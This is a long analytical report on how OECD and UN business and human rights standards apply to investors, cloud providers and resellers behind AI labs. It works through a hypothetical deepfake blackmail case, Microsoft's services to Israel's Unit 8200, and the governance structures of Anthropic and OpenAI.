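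The banks agreed at their own meeting that June to clarify some of their statements, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper on implications of UN* (2017). Their revised version, *Thun Group paper on the implications of UN Guiding Principle 13b* (2017), followed in December and moved the discussion away from contribution by concentrating on possible direct linkage. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy*, a blog post on the affair, criticizes the banks for dragging the debate back to whether they could contribute to harm at all, instead of how they might repair the damage.

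The UN office wrote for corporate and investment banks, but it noted that much of its reasoning would also apply to a bank's other business relationships. The reasoning also seems to apply beyond banks, since an investor that puts new money into a lab provides finance too, and a company that rents servers to the lab provides an ordinary commercial service. The UN office would presumably agree that these products are neutral, but still ask what the investor or server company did about the risks it knew of.

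### How many steps can a link cross?

Suppose instead that the blackmailer made the images with a photo-editing service. The company that runs the service licenses the model from the lab, and the lab rents servers from a cloud company. Two companies now stand between the cloud company and the blackmailer, so the cloud company might argue that its link to the harm is too long to be direct.

In a note published by the OECD (2014), Roel Nieuwenkamp, who chaired the 2011 negotiations on the OECD Guidelines, explained what he understood "directly linked" to mean. On his reading, a link can run through any number of steps, so a computer brand is directly linked to abuses in the mining of the minerals inside its computers, however many traders and smelters come in between. A link also requires no causality, which matters only for causing and contributing. The negotiators added "directly" to exclude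 extremely loose associations, not to create a lesser category of indirect links, although banks had described themselves as "indirectly linked" to their clients' abuses, as BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks’ human rights responsibilities* recounts. UBS relied on the exclusion of loose associations in the Hikvision case to argue that it was not linked at all, but that exclusion does not help a company that is merely several steps away.

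Nieuwenkamp also gave an example of where a link stops. A shoe brand buys its shoes from a manufacturer that makes T-shirts for another company in a different factory. The brand is linked to abuses anywhere in the production of its shoes, but not to abuses in the T-shirt factory.

By the same logic, a cloud company whose servers trained one of a lab's models is not linked to harm done with a different model that the lab trained and ran elsewhere. This limit protects shareholders less, because they own part of the whole lab.

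On a broad reading, the cloud company is linked to the blackmail if its servers trained or ran the model. This reading is supported by the UN office's advice that a bank can be linked to harm done by a business that its client funds with the bank's money.

Business groups have argued for a narrower responsibility. In its *Comments on the proposed changes to the OECD MNE Guidelines* (2022), BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, objected to due diligence on the selling side. It called this a new concept that went beyond existing international standards, and said it was unclear why, and how far, companies should account for harm from end use. The older examples of minerals and shoes lend the objection some support, because there the people harmed were those making the product, whereas the blackmail happens after the sale, with a product that the cloud company neither made nor sold. The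 UN office also requires a link between the company's own service and the harm, so having a client who does harm is not enough.

The governments kept the sale, licensing and use of products in the 2023 text, against BIAC's wishes. The lab is therefore linked to what its business customers do with the model. The text does not quite settle whether suppliers further back are linked too. The broad reading seems right for a cloud company whose machines processed the blackmailer's requests, but much weaker for a company that once sold the lab some networking equipment.

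If the blackmailer at the end of the chain was a private person using the photo service, the OECD's exception for individual consumers would apply, and the cloud company would be linked to the harm only through something the photo company or the lab did, such as switching off a safeguard.

Victims gain little from this argument, because a link brings them only a promise that the investor or cloud partner will use its influence. Distance does not rule out contribution, since the UN office says that contribution, like linkage, can exist beyond the first tier of a relationship.

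### Five backers of one model

The blackmail case can show how much the answer depends on particular facts. Suppose the lab is listed on a stock exchange and released its image model before finishing the filter for sexual images of real people. The blackmailer is still a small company that bought access from a reseller. The four-percent fund is an early venture investor with a seat on the lab's board. There are also an index fund, a compute provider, and a strategic investor (a company that invests partly for its own business), which makes phones and wants the model in them.

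All five know that people misuse image models. On the facts in the middle column, each is probably only linked to the blackmail. The additional fact in the right column would make each a contributor, or at least give the women a serious argument that it was one.

| Backer | What it knew and did | The added fact |
|---|---|---|
| Index fund | Held the shares because the index did, and wrote to the lab once about misuse | Holding a tenth of the votes, it helped to defeat a shareholder proposal to finish the filter, after reading reports of blackmail |
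| Venture investor | Knew that the filter was unfinished; its director voted to delay the release and lost | Its director voted against paying for the filter |
| Strategic investor | Pressed for release three months early, after the lab said that everything would be ready | The lab's engineers had warned it that the early date meant releasing without a working filter |
| Compute provider | Trained and ran the model under a contract that banned illegal use; had heard of no abuse of this model | For six months it received credible reports of such images, got no answer from the lab, and then extended the contract without conditions |
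| Reseller | Checked the customer's registration, found nothing odd and passed on the lab's safeguards unchanged | It had closed an earlier account of the same owner after complaints about fake nude images |

The venture investor is the easiest of the five cases because its vote is essentially the same as the steel plant example. The reseller resembles Company X with its union-busting customer, but the reseller's case is, if anything, worse because it had dealt with its customer before.

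The strategic investor is close to contributing even without the added fact. It raised the risk by asking for a release three months early, as the retailer did by setting an impossible delivery date, and its only defence is that it believed the lab. An investor making that request ought to ask what will be left out. If it never asked, and the lab volunteered a vague assurance, a strict reader could already call it a contributor.

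The compute provider did not design the filter or choose the customer, so the case against it, like the case against Company Y, is that it learned of the harm and carried on. Neither the OECD nor the UN office would treat it as a contributor on the day the first report arrived. The UN office's examples of reasonable steps for a bank are raising the problem with the client's leadership, persuading other banks to join in, and making further finance conditional. A compute provider could do much the same with its capacity, and signing a new contract with no conditions would be about the clearest evidence that it had not taken such steps.

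The index fund is the hardest case for showing contribution. It bought its shares from other investors, not from the lab, and its silence changes little. Even with the added fact that it opposed the proposal, the fund contributes only because it is large. If it held half a percent of the votes, its opposition would be too minor to count as contributing under the OECD's definition, and the fund would remain linked to the harm however bad its vote looked.

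None of the added facts concerns how much the backer earned from the model, and a large stake doesn't by itself make a backer a contributor. The size of the index fund's stake matters only because a larger vote does more damage when the fund votes the wrong way. Several of the backers could be contributors at once, each responsible for its own part.

### Is the line too vague?

Companies can fairly complain that nobody has told them how much weight each factor carries. The UN office concedes that it cannot provide an exhaustive checklist in advance and leaves disputes to dialogue or grievance procedures. A discussion draft, *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked*, proposes more concrete definitions, on the grounds that these terms affect how much due diligence and remedy the standards expect. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the strategic investor was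 contributing to harm before the engineers' warning, or whether the compute provider was doing so in its third month of reports.

A more precise rule would be easy to write, but it would probably be worse. The Thun Group's clear rule would have let a bank finance almost anything without having to help remedy the resulting harm. If a rule instead set a threshold of ten percent of the shares, it would excuse the venture investor who held four percent and voted against the filter.

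The vagueness also harms victims more than companies. If a bank disputes that it contributed to a harm, the UN office does not expect it to provide a remedy until a court or another binding process requires it to, so in a doubtful case the bank can wait. The women also cannot see the evidence they need. Whether the venture investor contributed depends on a board vote, and the case against the strategic investor depends on a warning that probably exists only in someone's email.

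### Does it pay not to look?

Several of the backers move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it because of what they know. The standards guard against rewarding ignorance, because both the OECD and the UN office also consider what a company should have known. A bank that misses a risk because it skipped proper due diligence, and so does nothing about it, can be contributing through that omission. According to the OECD, claims about harm do not have to be completely verified before a company looks further. *UN Human Rights office confirms banks' human rights responsibilities* (Wilde-Ramsing, 2021) reports the UN office's view that limited visibility, for example when a bank holds shares for a client, does not remove the responsibility to look.

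Looking for risks can also protect a company, because the UN office does not necessarily fault one that set sensible priorities, took reasonable steps and still missed a risk. In principle, then, a backer that asks questions and acts on the answers is safer than one that asks nothing.

In practice, companies probably still benefit a little from ignorance. What a company should have known depends partly on what it could see, and companies have some choice about that. For example, a compute provider may promise its customers never to inspect what they run on its servers. There are good privacy reasons for this promise, but it also gives the provider a truthful explanation for why it noticed nothing.

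Victims and campaigners can easily prevent backers from pleading ignorance of future harm by sending them the evidence. Once the women's lawyer has done so in a letter to the compute provider and the venture investor, each month that either fails to act makes it harder for that backer to maintain that it is only linked to the harm. The letter helps much less with harm done before it arrived. For pictures the blackmailer had already made, the women would still have to show what each backer knew, or should have known, at the time.

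## Are cloud companies and resellers responsible for what customers do with a model?

A compute provider that received the women's letter would probably reply that it only rents out machines, that thousands of other customers use the same data centres for payroll or hospital records, that it has promised all of them not to look at their files, and that it knew nothing about any blackmail. This argument is reasonable, but it becomes weaker once the provider knows about the harm, and weaker still if the provider adapted its service to that customer or carried on as before. It gives almost no defence to a company that sells the model itself.

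### The case for neutral infrastructure

Microsoft (2025) described its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense as "a standard commercial relationship" in which the ministry accepts the same terms as every other customer, including a ban on unlawful harm. Microsoft added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

Privacy is the strongest argument against holding cloud companies responsible for what their customers do. A cloud company that searched its customers' files for wrongdoing would be conducting surveillance, and hospitals and newspapers would be right to leave. The OECD's guidance also gives general-purpose suppliers some protection, because creating the general conditions for a harm does not necessarily count as contributing to it.

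The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls it an ethical failing for companies to say that they merely provide a service and that customers can use it as they see fit, because cloud companies choose every day who gets access and on what conditions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar point in defence of the company's freedom to act, telling employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Microsoft's terms also prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. A company with such terms can still say that it didn't know a customer was breaking them, but it can't say that how customers use its services is none of its concern.

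### Renting out machines and running models

A cloud company usually has more than one role. Under the OECD's AI guidance, it is a supplier of inputs (Group 1) when it rents computing power to a lab, and it is in Group 2, along with the lab, when it hosts the lab's model for customers. A company can also fall into Group 2 by adapting an existing model and re-releasing it.

The OECD uses "deploying" to mean making a system available, but in the European Union's AI Act a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. In the blackmail case, the reseller deploys the model in the OECD's sense, but the blackmailer's company is the deployer in the EU's sense.

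In November 2023, the UN B-Tech Project, which focuses on technology companies, distinguished between suppliers, companies in the AI life cycle and users (*B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, 2023).

Companies in both groups should carry out due diligence, but Group 2's activities include testing a system and monitoring it in use. A company that hosts a model for paying customers will therefore find it hard to argue that someone else is responsible for monitoring misuse. A company that only rented servers to the lab during training can argue much more convincingly that the lab and its resellers are responsible.

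The line between Groups 1 and 2 is less clear for marketplaces. The OECD lists app stores and payment platforms among the suppliers of inputs (Group 1), even though app stores also make AI products available to the public. A cloud company that offers a catalogue of models usually runs them on its own machines for each customer request, and the OECD puts operating a system for customers in Group 2. The company might still argue for Group 1 because its catalogue resembles an app store. A website that only lists models and earns a commission for sending buyers to the lab could make a more plausible case.

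Some resellers are small, and one with five employees can't test a frontier model. The OECD takes a company's size into account when deciding what to expect of it, and encourages large companies to support their smaller partners. The reseller could reasonably rely on the lab's tests, but if a customer used the model for blackmail, the reseller would still be the company that sold them access.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

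Microsoft's work for the Israeli military is the leading real-world case about a cloud company's responsibility, although frontier models are only part of it. Microsoft supplied storage, its own AI tools and, according to journalists, an OpenAI model.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and kidnapped around 250. The war that followed had killed more than 74,000 Palestinians in Gaza by December 2026, according to a lawyer quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). In January 2025 journalists working from leaked documents reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's AI products was 64 times higher at the end of March 2024 than in September 2023. Its use of OpenAI's GPT-4, which it got through Microsoft, also rose, according to Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in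 Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025). A month later the Associated Press reported that the military used Microsoft's tools to transcribe and translate intercepted Palestinian calls and messages, and fed the results into its own AI systems for choosing targets.

Microsoft reviewed the matter, hired an outside firm and interviewed dozens of employees. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. Fortune reported that Microsoft neither named the outside firm nor published its report, and did not directly answer several questions about how the military used its products.

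In August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call made a much more specific report, that Unit 8200, Israel's elite signals intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Yotam Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, summarises the reporting in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025). He writes that the unit went to Microsoft because its own servers could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Sources from the unit told the reporters that the calls had helped to plan air strikes and to justify arrests.

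Microsoft then ordered a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and did not open any of the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the story appeared, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions of one unit in the ministry.

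Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company confirmed that it still provided the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. It also still helps protect Israel's networks against cyberattacks. It has not said exactly which products it switched off.

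Microsoft's role varied with the service, and so did how much it acknowledged.

| Reported service | Microsoft's role in the OECD's terms | What Microsoft has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for intercepted phone calls | Supplier of infrastructure | Evidence for "elements" of the reporting; some storage disabled |
| Translation and speech-to-text tools | Developer and operator of AI systems | It sells the ministry AI services, including translation; some AI services disabled for one unit |
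| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Distributor and operator of another lab's model | Did not mention OpenAI in its three statements |
| Engineers' help in adapting Azure | Depends on what they adapted | It sells the ministry "professional services"; no comment on adapting Azure |

The OECD published its AI guidance after these events, and the guidance does not cover plain storage unless the data serve an AI system. The Guidelines themselves still apply to storage.

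The evidence about GPT-4 is the weakest. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* cites leaked documents in which translation and a large language model together accounted for almost three quarters of the ministry's usage. But it's impossible to tell from that figure whether the model was summarising intercepted calls or drafting supply orders.

### Did Microsoft contribute to the surveillance?

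The reporting describes Microsoft as more closely involved in the surveillance than a company that only rented out storage. Such a company, if it used its standard terms and had no reason to suspect what was in the storage, would be linked to the surveillance at most. The unit's commander settled the agreement with Microsoft's chief executive in Seattle in November 2021, according to the Abolitionist Law Center. Microsoft's engineers, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, then worked with the unit to build a separate area of Azure with its own security features. The Guardian put Microsoft's engineering support for Israeli intelligence units during the war at about 19,000 hours, worth $10 million, and IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) repeats the figure.

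Tailoring matters because a company that builds something for one customer has to learn what the customer wants it for. It also makes "general-purpose service" a poor description of what the company sold. But the tailoring in this case was partly for security, and a bank or hospital might order a separate, well-protected cloud for good reasons. The engineers' work counts towards contribution if it made the mass collection of calls easier, and designing a special area to receive an intelligence unit's recordings probably did.

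It is harder to say what Microsoft as a whole knew, because different people in the company knew different things. IHRB says that headquarters did not have all the information. Some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel seemed to understand its military purpose. In IHRB's view, the first review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". The executives' lack of information may excuse them personally, but it is a weak defence for the company, because the standards also count what a company should have known. Otherwise a multinational could protect itself by letting its local subsidiaries keep secrets.

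Public information also gave reason for concern. Unit 8200 has long been known for bulk surveillance, and in January 2024 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take measures to protect civilians in Gaza. Anyone checking a new contract with the unit after that date should have asked what the contract was for.

The second review also weakens the defence that respect for privacy kept Microsoft from knowing how its services were used. Microsoft's own accounts and emails were enough to support parts of the story, and those records presumably existed before any journalist called. Smith partly answers this point. He thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft may therefore have needed a tip to know where to look, but once it had one, it didn't need to read anyone's files. It also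 chose to examine individual military requests after the October 2023 attack, when it gave Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

Microsoft's responsibility also depends on what it did after each warning. Eight months passed between the leaked documents of January 2025 and its September decision, and it spent part of that time reassuring the public. It acted within weeks once the Guardian gave it precise allegations, which counts strongly in its favour for the period after August 2025 but can't undo any contribution it made between 2022 and 2025.

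On the reported facts, there is a good case that Microsoft contributed to the mass surveillance, and a weaker one that it contributed to the bombing. The second depends on what the military did with particular recordings and AI tools, which the reviewers had no access to. The Decoder (2026) notes that it is still unclear exactly what the unit stored and how it used the data. Microsoft's general description of its human rights programme mentions causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, but the company has not said whether any of the three applies to Unit 8200. If it contributed, it would owe a share of the repair to the people it helped to spy on.

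Berger raises a fair objection to judging suppliers this way. If Microsoft opposes the surveillance programme itself, and not just the use of its cloud for it, should it also worry about the unit's copies of Word, Excel and Windows? Under the OECD's test, the answer depends on how much the product helps. An intelligence unit could easily replace its spreadsheets, and they add very little to its ability to spy on people, but this unit had lacked storage for millions of calls a day. A translation tool or a language model would fall between the two, closer to the storage if it let analysts get through recordings nobody would otherwise have had time to hear.

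### The warnings and Microsoft's answers

In December 2025 a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft's chief executive and president a formal notice, warning that continuing to serve the Israeli military exposed the company and its leaders to civil and criminal liability for aiding and abetting grave crimes. The groups demanded that Microsoft end all unlawfully used services and make restitution. The Business & Human Rights Centre invited Microsoft to respond, but the company did not.

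Shareholders voted days later on a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well its human rights due diligence works. Microsoft's board opposed it, saying the company already had a "longstanding robust" programme in line with the UN principles and the OECD Guidelines (The National, 2025). The proposal lost with a little over 26% support, which is a lot for a resolution that management opposes.

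Access Now, Amnesty International, EFF and two other groups wrote to Microsoft in May 2026. They listed services beyond the one Microsoft had investigated, including a system that the military uses to manage the register of Palestinian residents. They asked, among other things, what business Microsoft still had with Unit 8200, when it would publish its findings and how it would compensate the Palestinians affected.

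In a five-page summary published on 4 June, Microsoft promised stronger human rights checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews when circumstances change, better guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology. It also promised to look at how it manages security clearances outside the United States, which may be the most useful of the measures. An employee with a foreign government's clearance may be forbidden to tell headquarters what the customer is doing, in which case headquarters' policies will be of little use.

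The summary did not mention compensation, that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and several other managers had left, or that the subsidiary now reported to Microsoft France. EFF, which had signed the letter in May, welcomed these changes as a sign that someone could lose their job for ignoring the company's human rights commitments, but complained that outsiders had to guess at the connection.

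In *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report*, Investor Advocates for Social Justice commends Microsoft for publishing a summary but objects that it concerns one contract with one unit, and that journalists, not the company's own checks, discovered the misuse. The group also raises concerns about other customers, such as the US immigration agency ICE, which reportedly tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. Microsoft says it does not believe that ICE uses the cloud for mass surveillance, but it was at least as confident in its 2025 statement about Gaza.

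The investors resubmitted the proposal for the annual meeting of 8 December 2026. Its backers held more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, nearly four times as much as the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The evening before the meeting, the legal groups sent a second warning. They demanded the full findings on Unit 8200 and an independent investigation of every contract with the Israeli government that might contribute to violations. They also accused Microsoft of an "unacceptable lack of urgency and transparency".

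On the same day, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on a whistleblower's records, which Amnesty's technical staff reviewed. According to the records, Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and login functions, which gives the Dutch authority a reason to investigate. Unlike a National Contact Point, a data protection authority can fine a company and order it to change its practices. IHRB says Microsoft had already been alarmed by the risk under European law in the Unit 8200 affair.

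A supplier is linked to a harm only if the service it provides is linked to that harm. Microsoft's work protecting Israeli hospitals from hackers, for example, would not become wrongful because a military unit misused its storage. But Microsoft's first review missed a surveillance programme of this size, so the company has little reason to trust what it believes about the other units it serves. It should at least have extended the second review to them, starting with those that use its AI tools for intelligence or targeting.

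### When another supplier is waiting

Cutting off Unit 8200 may not have changed much for the people under surveillance. Israeli officials told the press that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that its capabilities were undamaged. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Centre, intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

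The standards apply to each company's own part in a harm, and the availability of another supplier doesn't make that part any smaller. The argument that refusing such a customer is pointless also becomes less convincing with each company that refuses. If the move took place, Amazon was in a worse position than Microsoft had been in 2021, because by then the public knew what the recordings were. EFF says that Google and Amazon both provide services to the Israeli defence ministry, and that neither has been as responsive as Microsoft despite years of criticism.

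Palantir, an American data analysis company, can hardly claim to be neutral. It has described one of its products as an "AI-powered kill chain", and it announced a strategic partnership with Israel in January 2024. Palantir maintains that reports of its involvement in the war are inaccurate. Selling a targeting system does not by itself make a company a contributor to abuses, because killing enemy fighters can be lawful in war. But a company that sells one knows what it is for, and IHRB criticises Palantir for apparently never asking whether its customers' targeting distinguishes fighters from civilians.

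Palantir also distributes a frontier model. Its Maven platform brought Anthropic's Claude into the American military's work, and IHRB says the model played a part in lethal operations. Anthropic had its own $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and talks over new terms broke down in February 2026. The department wanted permission for "any lawful use", a clause that expresses the neutrality argument. Anthropic refused because it read the clause as allowing fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

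The government then declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, which effectively shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued, Microsoft filed a brief in its support, and a federal court temporarily blocked the decision. A small reseller that refused the same clause could lose its largest customer and would be much less able to pay for a lawsuit.

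## How much influence do investors have over an AI lab?

A fund that is only linked to the blackmail still has a duty to use its influence on the lab. At Anthropic and OpenAI, very little of that influence comes from votes. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but cannot elect a director. Investors can press a lab in other ways, most of which work with any kind of share, but their effect depends on how much the lab needs the investor.

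### Ways of pressing a lab

Shareholders normally elect the directors and approve mergers and changes to the company's charter. A shareholder with four percent of the votes can change the outcome only if the other holders are almost evenly split.

A seat on the board gives an investor more influence, because a director reads the lab's plans before they become public and votes on them. But a director owes loyalty to the company, not to the fund that nominated her, and usually isn't allowed to pass on what she learns. Some investors get only an observer, who attends meetings and reads the board papers but can't vote.

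Investors can also negotiate vetoes, usually over the sale of the company, the issue of shares that rank above their own, and changes to their rights. A veto over releasing a model would be very unusual. An investor could still consent to a sale in exchange for a promise about safeguards, but that would use up a veto it had negotiated to protect its money.

Information rights entitle an investor to accounts and other reports, and consultation rights require the lab to ask for the investor's opinion before certain decisions. These rights don't let the investor block a decision, but either one makes it harder for the investor to claim ignorance later.

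Some investors pay in stages, releasing each part when the lab meets a condition. The two sides can agree on any condition, so a fund could hold back its last payment until the lab finishes a filter for sexual images. An investor can also threaten to stay out of the next funding round, or criticise the lab in public. Public criticism is the easiest option and any investor can use it, although a lab may leave a critic out of later rounds.

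An investor whose shares carry no votes cannot vote for directors or file shareholder proposals, a right American rules reserve for holders of voting shares. Both labs are incorporated in Delaware, where the investor can still vote on charter changes that would worsen the rights of its own class of shares, but this protects its shares rather than the public. The investor also keeps its other means of influence, because they rest on contracts, money or speech.

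### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations, a legal form for businesses with a stated social purpose. Anthropic explains in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could therefore pay for an expensive filter without having to show that it raises profits.

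Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so the women in the blackmail case can't. In a listed company, a holder needs 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million was about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, but it would probably lose, because directors are protected if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. The legal form mostly gives directors more freedom from shareholders, including those who want more caution.

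### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains the company's five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, with one vote per share. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N, which has the same economic rights but no votes. Employees get a class that votes only on certain matters.

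The holders of two shares decide nearly everything else at Anthropic. One share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors and have no financial interest in it. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. The other share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Anthropic warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

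If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, it is cast in proportion to the public's votes. The founders lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Class N shares become Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon's shares can gain votes only if Amazon sells them.

Investors had slightly more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the earlier arrangement. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one of seven directors. Issuing certain new stock without that director's approval triggered protection against dilution. The founders' share now decides every seat that the trust doesn't fill, so investors no longer have their own director, though they can now sell their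 shares on an exchange.

It isn't obvious who can overrule the trust. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders do it, and assumed that the trust's own agreement, unpublished at the time, had some mechanism. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole filing when it came out, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can. Neither writer says that outside investors could do it on their own.

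*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts with milestones that Anthropic must meet to receive money from Amazon and Google. $30 billion of Google's funding can be tied to revenue targets, and Amazon's can be tied to units of computing capacity. The chip maker Broadcom lends Anthropic money for chip rent at 9% interest, which rises to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. The known conditions concern chips and sales, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of these agreements, so they could also contain a safety condition.

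Payments tied to revenue targets give an investor real influence, but that influence may make the lab less careful. A lab that must reach a target to get its next billion has a reason to accept customers quickly and to release a model before its safety filter is ready. If a lab did that and harm followed, the investor would have some difficulty arguing that it had not encouraged the harm.

### OpenAI after its restructuring

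OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company in which investors hold shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October so that the state would not object to its restructuring, the foundation alone appoints the directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to create almost any new share that votes on the election of directors, so an investor can't simply buy such a vote.

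Shareholders can remove up to a third of OpenAI's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan. But Delaware's attorney general announced that the foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove directors, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports. The California text supports the campaigners, since it uses the word "sole" for appointing directors but not for removing them.

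Shareholders would find this power hard to use. The foundation held 26% of the company at the time, so if each share counts equally in such a vote, about nine tenths of the other shares would have to combine to reach two thirds without it. Even then, the foundation would choose the replacements.

On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. They may therefore listen to an investor who wants the filter finished before release, but not to one who wants an early release for revenue. A committee of the foundation can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The memorandum doesn't define safety and security precisely, though, so a director might regard fake nude images as an ordinary product matter.

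Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that directors who serve on both will struggle to keep their duties apart, and that the foundation has a reason to prefer speed, because it gets extra shares if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years.

One investor did change OpenAI's structure. In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, an amount that could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to Delaware News (2025), OpenAI dropped that idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI a deadline, but the attorneys general used their legal powers to settle who would control the company.

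The table gives the largest stakes and, for comparison, the bodies that choose the directors. The final figures for Amazon and Google come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), and Microsoft's from the San Mateo Daily Journal. OpenAI has raised more money since, so its older shareholders' percentages have probably fallen.

| Holder | Share of the company | Say over directors | Other known rights |
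|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Anthropic) | 14.6% | None | Notes that would lift it to 23.6% if it converted them all |
| Google (Anthropic) | 13.4% | None | Can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | One share with no economic rights | Elects the majority | Advance notice of certain actions, at least before the listing |
| Founders' company (Anthropic) | One share with no economic rights | Decides the remaining seats | 50.1% of votes on most other matters |
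| Microsoft (OpenAI) | About 27% in October 2025 | Can join a two-thirds vote to remove some | Use of OpenAI's research methods |
| SoftBank (OpenAI) | About 11% at the end of 2025 | Can join the same vote | Agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, in three instalments during the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025 | Appoints all, can remove any | Vetoes; can halt releases |

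Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods would last until 2030 or until OpenAI verifiably reached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work), whichever came first. Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in the same deal.

Minority investors are no better placed to influence the other big American labs. Mark Zuckerberg has about three fifths of the votes at Meta, Google's founders have about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

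### What the competition authorities found

Governments have examined these investments for their effect on competition, not on people like the women in the blackmail case. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the labs, part of their revenue, and rights of consultation, control and exclusivity that varied from deal to deal. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information.

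The last finding matters most for responsibility because an investor with that kind of access can't easily claim it was too far from the lab to know about a serious risk. However, the report doesn't show that anyone used these rights to ask about safety.

Lina Khan, who headed the commission when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic concedes much of this in its prospectus, which describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as at once investors, customers, distributors and competitors.

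Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied a test of "material influence", meaning an investor's ability to materially affect the policy a company follows in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. Holding more than 25% of the votes is usually enough. The CMA may also examine holdings of 15% or more, and smaller ones only in exceptional cases. It also considers board seats and other ties, such as finance or supply.

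The three decisions on the main labs came out differently:

- Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024: the CMA had no jurisdiction, because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small. It didn't have to decide whether Amazon had influence.
- Google and Anthropic, November 2024: Google had not acquired material influence.
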